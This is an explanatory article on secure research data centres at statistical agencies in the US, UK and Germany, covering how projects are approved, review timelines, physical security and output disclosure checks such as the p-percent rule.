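# Secure Research Environments at Statistical Agencies

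## What these facilities are and why they exist

A secure research environment is a facility where researchers analyse confidential records that they cannot take away. The records are microdata, with one row for each person, household or firm, rather than the totals and averages that a statistical agency publishes. Researchers apply with a proposed project, work in a secure room or over a restricted connection, and can take out only results that staff have checked. Examples include the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), which the US Census Bureau runs with universities and other hosts, and the Secure Research Service (SRS) of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) also has a research data centre (Forschungsdatenzentrum, or FDZ).

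An old argument about jobs shows why researchers need such records. Politicians and business groups in the United States often say that small firms create most new jobs, and published tables of employment by firm size seemed to support them. But nearly all new firms are small, and for years no public data on firm size and job creation included the age of the firms, so nobody could tell from the tables whether being small or being new drove the growth. *Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2010) separated the two with a confidential Census Bureau file that follows US non-farm businesses from 1976 to 2005. The analysis required records of the same firms year after year and information on which firm owned each workplace, because a new branch of a national retail chain is a new workplace but not a new firm, and a merger increases a firm's payroll without creating jobs. After accounting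 for age, the study found no systematic relationship between firm size and growth.

The same records also showed that far more jobs were created and destroyed than net employment growth would suggest. Employment grew by an average of 2.2% a year, with jobs created at a rate of 17.6% and destroyed at a rate of 15.4%.

Researchers now use confidential Census records to study quite different questions. *Census Bureau's Center for Economic Studies Publishes 11 Working Papers* (2026), a notice from October, lists papers on the victims of US wildfires and on the working lives of twins.

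### Why removing the names is not enough

Suppose an agency took a business survey, deleted the names and addresses, and put the file online. These five invented records come from one small district:

| Record | Industry | Employees | Opened | Annual sales | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bakery | 6 | 2011 | £0.4m | £19,000 |
| 2 | Bakery | 9 | 1998 | £0.7m | £21,500 |
| 3 | Car repair | 5 | 2015 | £0.5m | £26,000 |
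| 4 | Cement | 740 | 1962 | £210m | £38,500 |
| 5 | Car repair | 7 | 2004 | £0.8m | £27,000 |

Anyone who lives in the district knows who owns the cement works. They can identify record 4 from its place, trade and rough size, and then learn its sales and pay, which a competitor would like to see. The bakeries are a little safer, but a customer who remembers that one of them opened in 1998 can identify its record too. Records about people carry the same risk. A district may have only one 61-year-old vet, so anyone who knows her age and job can find her row and read her income.

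The agency can make the file less specific by replacing "cement" with "manufacturing", the district with a region, and 740 employees with "250 or more". This works tolerably for household surveys, where many people have similar characteristics, and ONS has long deposited anonymised social surveys in a public archive. It mostly fails for business and health data. Ritchie (2008), in *Secure access to confidential microdata*, explained that anonymising such data is rarely feasible because, given how their characteristics are distributed, it tends to destroy whatever a researcher wanted to study. For example, a file that disguises every large plant is of little use for studying large plants. The Census Bureau's *2007 Research Report* (2008) says that its staff also looked into public files of business microdata in 1990 and concluded that they could not, at that time, make any that kept the answers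 confidential.

ONS business surveys all carry a common reference number, so a researcher can link a company's productivity in one survey to its research spending in another. Linking saves the company from filling in a third form, but it also increases the risk that somebody will recognise the company, because the combined record has more columns.

### A promise and its price

Firms and households provide these details under a legal promise of confidentiality. In the United States, that promise rests mainly on section 9 of Title 13 of the US Code, which the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) summarises. Officials may use the answers only for statistics and may not publish anything that could identify a particular person or establishment. Only sworn staff may examine individual reports, so outside researchers take the same oath and receive what the Census Bureau calls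 Special Sworn Status. Courts may not admit a census report as evidence without the respondent's consent. Wrongful disclosure carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both, and a general federal law on fines may raise the amount.

An agency could keep this promise perfectly by letting nobody in. In the 1980 edition of his textbook on industrial organisation, the economist F. M. Scherer complained that the Census Bureau had stopped granting access to outside scholars, and that data that had cost tens of millions of dollars "lie unanalyzed in Census Bureau files". He thought this was as wasteful as congressional junkets. Shirley Kallek, who ran the Bureau's economic programmes at the time, agreed and argued that her directorate was sitting on a goldmine. Scherer later used the Bureau's data himself, and the passage does not appear in the 1990 edition.

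Vom Berge, Brenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Ein Remote-Desktop-Zugang zu amtlichen Mikrodaten in Deutschland*, describe Germany's research data centres as the means of reconciling two conflicting constitutional rights: the individual's right to control personal information and the freedom of research in Article 5 of the Basic Law.

Agencies can also publish fine detail by adding small random errors to the figures. By August 2026 the US Commerce Department, the Census Bureau's parent, had restricted the Bureau's use of these methods. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families, in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), warned that the Bureau might publish less as a result. If it does, researchers will need the confidential records to answer more of their questions.

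### The ladder of access

Most agencies settle the conflict by offering several versions of their data and keeping tighter control over the more detailed ones. The German centres have an unusually explicit scheme. The table lists their versions from least to most detailed, following vom Berge and colleagues.

| Route | Who may use it | Where the records stay | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public file | Anyone | Anywhere | Low; usually too little for a research project |
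| Licensed file | Research institutions, for a named project | The researcher's institution | Moderate |
| Remote desktop | Research institutions, from their own premises | The agency's servers | Well above a licensed file |
| Remote execution | Research institutions, from anywhere | The agency's servers | Everything except names, addresses and similar identifiers |
| Physical enclave | Research institutions, at a guarded workstation | The agency's servers | The same as remote execution |

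A public file usually protects people by leaving most of them out and grouping the rest. The Census Bureau's Public Use Microdata Sample, for instance, contains only small samples of the answers to its American Community Survey. An agency knows who has a licensed file, but it can't see what happens to the data after a university downloads them, so it still has to blur them a good deal. For the same reason, the Australian Bureau of Statistics tightly limits the detail in the microdata that registered users may download.

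With remote execution, researchers send a program to the agency, which runs it on the full records, checks the output and returns it. Because the researchers never see a record, the German centres can let people anywhere work with such detailed data. Working this way can be painful. In 1965 the Harvard economist Zvi Griliches began a project to match a survey of industrial research spending to census records, and his team presented a final draft in 1975. Only Census Bureau employees could touch the microdata, so they did all the matching and ran all the regressions.

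In one variation, researchers develop their program on artificial records that resemble the real ones, and the agency then runs it on the confidential data. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) describes how the Census Bureau does this with a synthetic version of a US income survey.

A remote desktop shows the agency's screen on the researcher's own computer. Researchers can look at the records and correct their own mistakes as they work, but cannot download anything. The German scheme places remote desktops below remote execution because German legal opinion treats viewing the screen as a transfer of data, so the centres must first alter the records until re-identifying anyone would take disproportionate effort. The agency also does not control the room where the researcher views the screen, and Bailie and Gong note that agencies still disagree about how safe this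 is. In a physical enclave, the researcher must work in a guarded room that the agency controls.

### The Five Safes

In 2003 ONS devised a checklist for assessing all these routes together, which agencies in many countries have since adopted as the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, phrase each item as a question. Is this an appropriate use of the data (safe projects)? Can the agency trust the users to follow the rules (safe people)? How well does the place or system protect the data (safe settings)? Do the data hold more detail than the project needs (safe data)? Could the published results identify somebody (safe outputs)? The word "safe" misleads some readers, because the five items are scales rather than pass-or-fail tests. When an agency releases an open file, it cannot control the projects, people or settings, so it has to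 put all the protection into the file itself. A secure facility can leave the data almost unchanged because it strictly controls everything else. The ONS laboratory went further by planning as if its data were always unsafe, with at least two controls against each danger. It used vetting and technical barriers against deliberate misuse, and technical barriers and output checks against accidents. Critics call the framework a box-ticking exercise, and Green and Ritchie concede that it can be one. They mention a UK government organisation that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they consider meaningless.

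### How the centres came about

The idea of a data centre on a campus dates from about 1964, when a committee of the American Economic Association advising the Census Bureau discussed regional centres at universities, each with a full set of the Bureau's data tapes. Confidentiality and cost delayed the idea for three decades.

In 1982 the Bureau opened its Center for Economic Studies to house data on the same manufacturing plants over time. Outsiders could send in programs for staff to run, or take the oath and work on the records directly. In 1992 Robert McGuckin, the Center's head, proposed putting facilities in universities or in the Bureau's regional offices. The first opened in the Boston regional office in 1994. Ronald Coase, a Nobel laureate economist, welcomed it in a letter that the Bureau quotes in *About Center for Economic Studies*, and hoped that similar offices would follow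 if Boston went well. A second pilot opened at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1997 and closed in 2004.

By then the Bureau had asked universities and other nonprofit bodies to propose new centres. Its call of January 1998, reprinted in *Guidelines for the Development and Operation* (2017), gave the programme two goals, to promote academic research and to improve the Bureau's own data. The second was necessary because the law that permits the partnerships requires a benefit to the Bureau. The Bureau expected up to four more centres within two or three years. The Los Angeles and Berkeley centres opened in 1999, Duke University's in 2000, and the Michigan and Chicago centres in 2002. By 2007 the network had nine sites.

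Germany's research data centres came later, but in quick succession. The Federal Statistical Office founded its centre in 2001, the statistical offices of the federal states founded theirs in 2002, and the IAB, the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, followed in 2004. The IAB's research data centre (FDZ) gives outside researchers access to records from the agency's administration and from the notices that register workers for social insurance.

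ONS launched its Virtual Microdata Laboratory in London in January 2004. At first it covered only business surveys, and ten academics used it for about six projects. South and Corti recall in *Celebrating 21 years of the Secure Research Service (SRS)* that the team had four people and that researchers had to book a session and travel to a secure room. By the start of 2008 the laboratory had 89 live projects. ONS renamed it the Secure Research Service in November 2017.

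### Present size

The SRS now has roughly ten times as many projects as in 2008. The Office for National Statistics counted 868 current projects in July 2026, of which 254 had started in the previous twelve months. At that rate, with a steady total, projects would stay open for about three and a half years on average. South and Corti report about 1,900 researchers, more than 140 datasets, and more than 150 organisations that connect remotely. Many more people hold accreditation than use it. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) reports over 6,000 accredited researchers.

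In the United States, the Census Bureau operated 37 centres in February 2026, according to its page *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. Its page on the Boston centre reports over 150 active investigators there alone. In April 2025 the bureau put the number of projects using its data at more than 600, but that figure includes finished projects, so it is a poor measure of current activity. Applications through the common portal are a clearer measure of demand. Researchers use the portal to request access to confidential federal data, at these centres or by other routes. It received 317 applications in 2025 and 1,191 in total since it opened in December 2022, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *2025 SAP Annual Report*.

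There is no equally simple number for the IAB. *Research Data Centre (FDZ) of the German Federal Employment Agency (BA)*, a profile by the German social science data consortium KonsortSWD, lists the centre's datasets and the ways to access them, but not how many projects or users it has.

Facilities in other countries differ mainly in the kind of access they offer. When the ONS laboratory opened, Denmark was the only other European country running its facility from central servers. Remote desktops are now common for official microdata in Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Norway, and the Netherlands and France also use them. France's secure data centre, CASD, describes its rules in terms of the Five Safes. The Canadian Research Data Centre Network, like the American one, consists of physical enclaves.

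## How projects and researchers are approved, and how long it takes

A researcher new to the American centres can expect to wait five or six months between submitting a proposal and seeing any data. The Census Bureau starts checking researchers only after it has decided on the project, so the two waits add up.

### From first contact to first login

The process begins with the RDC administrator, the Census Bureau employee who runs the nearest centre. The Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, last revised in June 2026, advises applicants to contact the administrator early, because an administrator can read drafts, answer questions about the Bureau's data and help work out what the project could offer the Bureau.

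Researchers apply through the federal Standard Application Process (SAP) portal, which 16 statistical agencies and units share. Before it opened, nearly every agency had its own form and rules. The Data Foundation's *One Front Door Years in the Making* describes researchers trying to unlock "sixteen front doors". The portal's catalogue now lists 1,564 confidential datasets, according to NCSES, the statistical agency that manages it. Applicants select datasets, describe their question, methods, timetable and expected results, and explain why public data would not do. The *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* recommends first asking the agencies whether a single facility can offer all the data, since records from two agencies may be in different places.

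At the Census Bureau, at least two subject specialists and the policy office review each proposal. Other staff assess the disclosure risk and check that the data are available. The Bureau then approves the project, refuses it or asks for changes. Some applicants revise and resubmit several times. One Census application on the SAP Portal was approved only on its fourth submission. Another, *AI and Earning Managment* [sic], was refused at its first review, with no invitation to revise.

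Once the Census Bureau has approved the project, each team member applies for Special Sworn Status. The Bureau doesn't take the background paperwork earlier because applicants have no demonstrated need for the status until the project is approved. Applicants complete paperwork and online training and supply fingerprints. They then fill in an online background check covering where they have lived, studied, worked and travelled, and attend an interview. The Bureau makes the initial check, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does the final review and the interview. The federal government uses this level of investigation for moderate-risk posts. The Bureau tells applicants to allow at least three to four months, and longer if they are foreign nationals.

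Applicants of any nationality must have lived in the United States or its territories for 36 of the past 60 months and must belong to a US institution, requirements that exclude most scholars based abroad. They must also continue to live there throughout the project. The Bureau suspends the status of anyone who works outside the country for three months or more.

Successful applicants then take a lifelong oath of confidentiality. The Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) lists a maximum fine of $250,000 and a maximum prison term of five years for disclosure. Bureau employees face the same penalties. Title 13 sets the same maximum prison term but a maximum fine of $5,000.

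Researchers must also take courses every year on data stewardship, Title 13, tax records and cybersecurity. Even people whose projects use no tax data must take the tax course, because they might see a tax record in the room. The RDC administrator then provides a badge and arranges an account on the Bureau's servers. A project's term begins when the first team member logs in, so a team may prefer to delay logging in if one of its members is still waiting for clearance.

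### What the reviewers look for

The agencies now judge proposals by largely the same standards. Shalanda Young, then director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set six common standards in *Establishment of Standard Application Process Requirements on Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (Young, 2022) and barred agencies from adding others unless a law or regulation requires it. The Census Bureau adds a seventh, the benefit to its own programmes.

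| Standard | What the proposal must show |
|---|---|
| Statistical purpose | The project will describe groups, and has no commercial, regulatory or enforcement purpose |
| Allowed use | The project fits the law and the agreements under which the Bureau obtained the data |
| Benefit | The project will help the Bureau's own programmes |
| Disclosure limitation | The results will not identify any person or firm |
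| Demonstrated need | Public data cannot answer the question |
| Feasibility | The method, the team and the timetable are realistic, and the Bureau can support the work |
| Public trust | The project will not damage the Bureau's credibility with the public or with those who supply data |

The Bureau used to have five standards: benefit, scientific merit, need for confidential data, feasibility and low disclosure risk. Scientific merit is no longer a separate standard, though reviewers still examine the method when they judge feasibility.

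The standards on trust and feasibility leave an agency considerable discretion. It can reject a lawful, well-designed project because it thinks the project might make people less willing to answer surveys. It can also reject one because it is short of programmers or room, since Young counts the agency's own resources as part of feasibility.

The approval rate across all the agencies was 76% in September 2024, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (FCSM), but rates differ between agencies. The SAP Portal's *National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics* page lists 40 of that agency's 42 applications as approved. Most of those applicants wanted one or two surveys of graduates, whereas many applicants to the Census Bureau want a dozen or more files linked together, so the Center's high approval rate does not reflect leniency alone.

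### The benefit test

The benefit standard is the hardest for most academics to meet, because it doesn't depend on the quality or safety of the research. Title 13 lets the Census Bureau swear in outsiders only to assist with the Bureau's own work, so a visiting economist is legally a temporary helper. In its handbook, the Bureau tells researchers that nobody has a right to the appointment and that it uses people with this status "to further its agenda".

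The Bureau recognises thirteen kinds of benefit, and some projects provide one through their main research. On the SAP Portal's public list, one study examines how people's reported race and ethnicity change over time and what this implies for the population projections the Bureau produces. Another would design geographic areas for public files of business microdata. Other applicants have to find a benefit beyond their main research question. For example, a study on the same list examines whether a family's income during a child's infancy affects poverty and health in adulthood. The answer matters to anyone who designs tax credits, but the Bureau doesn't design them. A team in this position could also offer a report on how well survey answers about income match administrative records.

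The lead researcher must then report every year on progress towards the benefits the team promised, and the team must give the Bureau at least one working paper and one technical report. The technical report must be detailed enough for Bureau staff to reproduce the benefit. A team that wants more time must explain why the benefits require it.

The proposal also fixes the research questions for years. A researcher who has a new idea halfway through must ask for an expansion of scope or write a new proposal. Expansions are rare, and the Bureau allows no more than two per project. It will not release results outside the approved scope.

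### The stricter test for tax records

According to the Census Bureau, most of its business data and some of its household data contain federal tax information. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) supplies this information for the economic and decennial censuses and their related surveys, which Chapter 5 of Title 13 authorises. The predominant purpose of a project that uses it must therefore be to benefit those programmes. If a project uses only other data, the benefit can be a by-product.

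The test came out of an IRS review around 1999 to 2000, and the Bureau and the IRS now apply written criteria to projects that request tax information. Few economists could easily claim to meet these criteria if they were read literally. An economist studying whether small firms create jobs, for example, probably did not start out wanting to improve the economic census, but the proposal has to put that improvement first.

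Projects that use tax data may also need a second agency's approval. NCSES's *How long does it take to review an application?* gives the example of the Longitudinal Business Database, used in the study of small and new firms described earlier. Both the Census Bureau and the IRS must authorise its use, which doubles the time limit for a decision.

### Britain and Germany

The UK accredits people and projects separately under the Digital Economy Act 2017. To become an accredited researcher, an applicant must have quantitative training or experience, take a course on using data safely, pass a test and sign a declaration. Accreditation lasts five years and is not tied to one project, which helps explain why so many more people hold it than use the SRS. American researchers receive Special Sworn Status for a specific approved project.

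Each British project needs its own accreditation. The reviewers ask whether the research is ethical and serves the public good, and the applicant does not have to show any benefit to ONS. Since April 2025 applicants have used an online system called PASS. Unlawful disclosure carries up to two years in prison, compared with five in the United States.

German social law permits the release of social security records only for research on social benefits, the labour market and occupations, so an applicant to the IAB's FDZ must show a link to one of these fields. The IAB then signs a contract with the researcher's institution. A labour economist would almost always meet the German subject requirement, but would still have to identify a benefit to the Census Bureau when applying to an American centre.

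### Official deadlines and measured times

Young set a limit of 12 weeks for deciding on an application to one agency and 24 weeks for an application to several. No limit applies if someone outside the portal's agencies, such as a state government, must also agree. NCSES publishes the average number of days that reviews have taken for each type of application, so the averages do not show which agencies are slow.

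| Who must approve | Official limit | Average, December 2022 to December 2025 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 84 days | 75 days | 53 days |
| Several agencies | 168 days | 115 days | 129 days |
| A body outside the portal's agencies | None | 196 days | Not published |

Single-agency reviews have become faster. They averaged 53 days in 2025 and 75 days over the whole period, so the average before 2025 must have been above 75 days. By the same reasoning, reviews by several agencies have become slower.

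Applicants' total wait is longer than these figures because the official count excludes the time they spend on changes the agency requests. If an agency uses its full 12 weeks and the applicant spends a month on each of three revisions, the decision arrives almost six months after the first submission, but the agency has still met its deadline. NCSES compares its averages directly with the limits, so the averages probably exclude revision time as well.

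An agency that needs more time can get six more weeks by giving a written reason, and can ask the portal's governing board for further extensions. If it misses the deadline without an extension, the portal's managers notify the agency's statistical official and OMB, and the applicant may appeal. The portal treats an application as withdrawn if the applicant does not respond for six months.

The limits do not cover the background check, the training, the signing of agreements or any wait for a place. Researchers who want to link their own records on individuals to the Census Bureau's data need a signed agreement from every owner of those records. The Bureau typically takes about six weeks to make the files available after they arrive.

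### One application as a calendar

On 10 April 2026 the SAP Portal received an application for decennial census and American Community Survey records. The team asked for 60 months and named centres at Stanford and Duke and in the Rocky Mountain region. The Census Bureau was the only reviewer. The project is probably a study of how closely married and cohabiting partners resemble each other, because a project on that subject in the Bureau's public list requests the same seven datasets.

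The dates after 10 April in this table are projections based on the review times above and the three to four months that the Bureau advises allowing for clearance. They assume that nobody on the team already has Special Sworn Status.

| Stage | Average review (53 days) | Full 12 weeks | 12 weeks and one extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application received | 10 April 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
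| Decision | 2 June | 3 July | 14 August |
| Clearance and first login | 2 September to 2 October | 3 October to 3 November | 14 November to 14 December |
| End of the 60 months | September or October 2031 | October or November 2031 | November or December 2031 |

Any revisions would push these dates back. Even without them, a doctoral student who applied in April would be unlikely to see the data before the autumn term started, and the first results would then need an output check before leaving the centre.

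A colleague with an active clearance could start much sooner. Young told agencies not to repeat an investigation that is still in force, so in the fastest case the colleague might log in during June.

Business data may take longer. On 24 June 2026 the SAP Portal received an application for the Longitudinal Business Database and five other business files. The public entry lists only the Census Bureau as reviewer, which would put the deadline at 16 September. But according to NCSES's guidance, the database needs approval from both the Census Bureau and the IRS. If so, the 24-week limit runs until 9 December and a new researcher might not start until March or April 2027, so an applicant would be wise to plan for the longer wait.

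### What causes the delays

Some of the delay comes from the law. Congress requires projects to benefit the Bureau, and agreements with states give them a say over their own records. Applications that need outside approval take an average of 196 days, more than two and a half times the single-agency figure. OMB cannot set a deadline for a state government, so the portal has done little to reduce this part of the delay.

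The Census Bureau also points to weak proposals and recommends getting help from an RDC administrator, which it says will "greatly reduce the need for future revisions". This is plausible, since administrators know what reviewers tend to object to, but the Bureau offers no figures to support it.

The evidence on staffing is much stronger. In 2025 four agencies stopped reviewing applications, postponed their application window or withdrew datasets, and NCSES attributes all four cases to shortages of staff or other resources:

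- The National Center for Education Statistics paused its reviews in March.
- The IRS's statistics division, which takes applications only in June, postponed that year's round without setting a new date. A freeze on personnel work meant that it could not bring in the researchers it had approved in 2024 either.
- The Center for Behavioral Health Statistics and Quality paused its reviews in June and planned to resume in January 2026.
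- The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access in July to all but six datasets. It cancelled pending projects that used the suspended data and most of the ongoing ones.

Applications through the portal averaged about 440 a year in 2023 and 2024 and fell by more than a quarter in 2025, a drop that NCSES links to these pauses. Review times do not include any delay for the researchers whom the IRS approved in 2024, because they are measured only up to the decision. OMB responded with guidance that required the agencies to announce their pauses and report on them regularly, which kept researchers informed but did not add reviewers. In June 2026 the SAP Portal still carried a warning that the education and IRS programmes were not taking new applications.

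The portal was also meant to end delays caused by each agency having its own procedures. It has produced a common form, common standards and published review times, but it has done less to simplify the checks on researchers. In 2022 Young asked for recommendations within a year on how agencies could accept one another's training and paperwork. In January 2026 NCSES still listed simpler security credentials among its goals.

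Researchers approved through the shared portal still have to complete a separate set of forms. The Federal Register's *Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* announced in 2022 that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis would collect their security information outside the portal, after approval. In July 2026 the two agencies proposed to extend this arrangement and invited comments until 8 September. The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* publicised the consultation to data users.

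Learn Laws's *Census Bureau and BEA Seek Public Input on Data Security Requirements* (2026), a summary by a training company, lists what applicants may have to complete. The Census forms include a declaration for federal employment, a release for a credit check and a twice-yearly update on contact details and travel. The agencies estimate that the forms and training take 433 minutes (a little over seven hours) per response for the Census Bureau and 57 minutes for the Bureau of Economic Analysis. They expect a total of 2,450 hours a year, enough for at most about 340 Census responses.

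The consultation asked whether these estimates were accurate and how the agencies could reduce the burden. Shorter forms would be welcome but would barely shorten the wait of three to four months, because the paperwork and training take only seven hours. Most of the wait is for the background investigation, which the proposal would keep.

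## How a physical research data centre works

Once researchers have passed the background check and taken the oath, they can start work at an FSRDC, a locked room, often at a university, with a few terminals. The terminals are connected to a computer centre in Bowie, Maryland, where the data stay.

### A day in the room

A typical centre has about nine terminals, and at some sites researchers must book one in advance. On arrival they scan their badges, even if a colleague has just opened the door. Except in an emergency such as a fire, they may not let anyone else in, including cleaners, security guards and fellow researchers who have forgotten their badges.

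Researchers may not bring in laptops, tablets or USB sticks. The Census Bureau's rules on phones are inconsistent. Its February 2026 handbook lets researchers keep a phone with them and listen to downloaded music, but forbids calls, texts and anything that uses the internet. The bureau's web page *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*, last revised in September 2025, permits phones only for emergencies. The handbook is newer, but a new researcher would be wise to ask the administrator which rule applies.

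The terminal is a thin client, a computer with no hard drive that displays a server's screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. Researchers log in twice, first to the Census Bureau's virtual desktop and then to the Linux system where they do their analysis. Their user name is informally called a "James Bond ID". If they neither log in nor change their password for 24 days, the system disables the account and they must ask the administrator to have it restored.

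They then see a project space that they share with their team. There they can use standard statistical software such as Stata, SAS, R and Python, but they can open only the datasets that the Bureau approved for the project. Large calculations go into a queue. In the files on people, the Bureau replaces names, addresses and Social Security numbers with a code for each person, so that researchers can link a person's records across files without knowing who the person is.

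Co-authors at different centres can write freely to each other in a chat program inside the secure system. They may also telephone from one centre to the other, but the lines are not secure, so they can't mention any result that staff have not cleared. The FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) suggests that both open the same document and direct each other to, say, column 2, row 5. If they meet for lunch, they can't discuss uncleared results at all, even though both have taken the oath.

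Researchers can print, and every page carries a watermark forbidding disclosure. If a page contains tax information, they must log it when they print it and again when they shred it. Handwritten notes may not leave the room either, so anyone who wants to keep them has to type them up and submit them for the same check as the results.

Most researchers can use the room at night and on holidays, but the minimum staffing is one administrator for 20 hours a week. Researchers can therefore do a good deal of work with no staff present.

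### What the security measures prevent

The host institution builds the room to the Census Bureau's specification. In its 2017 guidelines, the Bureau asks for walls that run "slab-to-slab", from the structural floor to the structural floor above, because an intruder could climb over an ordinary office wall that stops at a suspended ceiling. It also asks for solid doors, locks, bars or security film on the windows, and bars or heavy mesh over any air duct wide enough for a person to crawl through. Because some projects use tax records, the room must also meet the IRS's security rules.

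The Commerce Department's security office inspects the room before it opens and periodically afterwards. It also runs the badge readers and cameras, and can watch the footage at Census Bureau headquarters. The host supplies the alarm and the motion sensors.

| Measure | What it makes difficult | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full-height walls, solid doors, barred ducts | Breaking in | What authorised people do inside |
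| Badge readers | Entering without permission | That nobody lends a badge or holds the door |
| Cameras and motion sensors | Entering or misbehaving unnoticed | That somebody checks the footage and responds to alarms |
| Thin clients | Copying files to a disk or USB stick | Notes, photographs and memory |
| Isolated network | Emailing or uploading data | That nobody uses a phone's own connection |
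| Central servers | Stealing data by stealing equipment | The staff and security of the computer centre |
| Activity logs | Browsing records without leaving a trace | That staff notice unusual behaviour |

A physical research data centre holds no census or tax files on site, so a burglar who stole every terminal would get none. Printouts could still expose data if researchers had failed to lock them away or shred them.

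No equipment can stop researchers from remembering what they have seen, such as the sales of the only large cement works in a district. The Bureau relies on the oath and the threat of prison to deter them from repeating it. The thin client still limits the scale of a leak, because researchers can memorise a few figures or photograph a few screens but cannot download a file that might contain millions of records.

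### Bringing in data and code

Researchers often need to add data of their own, such as a list of factories affected by a new regulation, but they can't load it themselves. The lead researcher signs a form and sends it to the RDC administrator. Small public files can go by email, while large, confidential or privately owned ones go through a secure link. Bureau staff then place the data in the project space.

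If the approved proposal did not mention the dataset, the team must first explain why the project needs it, whether they will link it to other records, and how it helps deliver the benefits they promised the Bureau. Linking matters for security because linked records are easier to recognise.

Researchers can bring in code in a similar way. They can write a program at home and email it to the administrator with another form, as long as the program contains no data. Programs can also move between projects, and the Bureau keeps a shared library of code so that each team doesn't have to clean the same files from scratch.

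Reviewers check code before it leaves the centre, because programs can reveal confidential facts. According to the FSRDC, selecting people with incomes above $100,000 is usually acceptable, since anyone might choose that figure, but a cutoff of $104,326 is not, because the researcher probably took it from the data. County codes are also a problem, since the list of counties in the sample is confidential for many surveys. More journals now require authors to publish their code, and reviewers are receiving substantially more and larger requests to release it.

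### Checking the results

The output check starts when the researcher puts the results in a folder with the programs that produced them, a memo, and statistics on the sample behind each number. The administrator reviews the folder and sends it to a disclosure avoidance officer at headquarters, who can approve most requests. Difficult requests go to the Disclosure Review Board, which Quinterno (2026) describes as an internal committee of 12. The board meets on Mondays and needs requests by noon on the previous Wednesday. Once a request is approved, the Bureau emails the files to the researcher, and it never releases results on paper.

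The simplest rule sets a minimum number of people or firms behind each figure. The FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) requires at least three for national estimates. For estimates that draw on tax records, the minimum rises to 10 for a single state, 20 for most smaller areas and 100 for a ZIP code.

Counting firms is not enough when one is much larger than the rest. Suppose a researcher wants to publish the total sales of five cement companies. In both groups below, which use invented figures, the largest company sells £210 million and the second largest £90 million.

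| Sales, £ million | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest company | 210 | 210 |
| Second largest | 90 | 90 |
| Other three together | 15 | 30 |
| Total to be published | 315 | 330 |

The second-largest company can make the closest estimate of the largest company's sales. In group A, it subtracts its own £90 million from the published total and learns that the largest company sells at most £225 million, which is only 7% above the true figure. The estimate gets closer as the other three companies' sales get smaller.

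The p-percent rule limits how close it can get. If *X* is the total, *x*₁ the largest contribution and *x*₂ the second largest, the Bureau will release the total only if

*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ (*p* / 100) × *x*₁.

The left-hand side is the smaller companies' combined contribution. If *p* were 10, they would have to contribute at least £21 million. Group A fails with £15 million, and group B passes with £30 million.

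The real value of *p* is secret because knowing it would help a company estimate a rival's sales more closely. In group B, the second-largest company can subtract its own sales from the total and conclude that the largest company sells at most £240 million. If it also knew that *p* was 10, it could work out that the three small companies together must sell at least a tenth as much as the largest. The largest company's sales could then be no more than £240 million divided by 1.1, or about £218 million, which is much closer to the true figure of £210 million.

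For data from before 1992, the Bureau uses an older test, which limits the two largest companies' share of the total. That limit is also secret. If it were 90%, group B would fail, because its two largest companies account for 91% of sales.

Most economists want to publish regression coefficients, which measure how one thing varies with another while holding other factors constant. Coefficients usually reveal less about individual respondents than totals do, so the disclosure rules are less strict. For many regressions on business data, the researcher has to show only that one or two firms don't supply too many of the observations. This is one reason the Bureau tells researchers to favour models over large tables.

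### Risks from combining results

A result that is safe by itself may still reveal confidential information when compared with another. The FSRDC gives the example of a researcher who publishes the same analysis for all of Louisiana and for Louisiana without New Orleans. Subtracting one from the other could reveal the result for New Orleans. Researchers must look for these hidden groups, including those created by comparison with their earlier releases, and show that each group passes the tests. Even a small change to a sample between two drafts of a paper can expose a few firms, so the Bureau strongly discourages releasing preliminary results.

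Reviewers also consider the number of results, because each published statistic narrows down what the underlying records could be, and an attacker with enough statistics may be able to reconstruct some records. An officer can approve up to 5,000 estimates from the same sample, but no more than one for every 30 people or firms in it. A team studying 3,000 companies could therefore release 100 estimates before it needed the board's approval. Estimates are counted across all of a project's requests, so splitting a request into smaller ones doesn't help, and reviewers may reject requests from teams that try to get around the limits.

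Several smaller rules remove unnecessary precision. Researchers round most estimates to four significant digits. They also round sample sizes, so 1,234 people becomes 1,200. They can't normally publish a true median, because it may be one person's exact income. Instead, they average at least 11 values around the middle.

The strictest rules apply to estimates for small places. If an area has fewer people than the least populous state, the researcher usually has to add random noise to the estimate and get the board's approval. Only about 4% of US counties are large enough to avoid these steps, so a national map that skipped them could show estimates for roughly 100 counties.

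### How long the check takes

In 2024 the FSRDC told researchers to allow at least eight weeks from when the officer receives a typical request to when the results are released. In its February 2026 handbook, the Census Bureau advises at least six weeks. Both figures are planning advice rather than measured averages, so they do not show that the checks have become faster. Requests that go to the board can take longer, and staff will not hurry a decision because of a conference deadline or because a project is ending.

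This is a substantial further delay for the applicant in the previous section's calendar, who might first log in at the beginning of September. If their results were ready by the end of October, they could expect to receive them in mid-December at the earliest, about eight months after applying.

Researchers who need something sooner can ask to release only the sign and statistical significance of their results. They might report that older firms have higher sales and that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, without giving its size. This usually takes about a week, and the results generally do not count towards the limit on estimates. A statement that two sets of results "are similar" does not qualify, because readers could infer something about the size of the numbers. Releasing programs also takes about a week, though a large package of code for a journal can take several.

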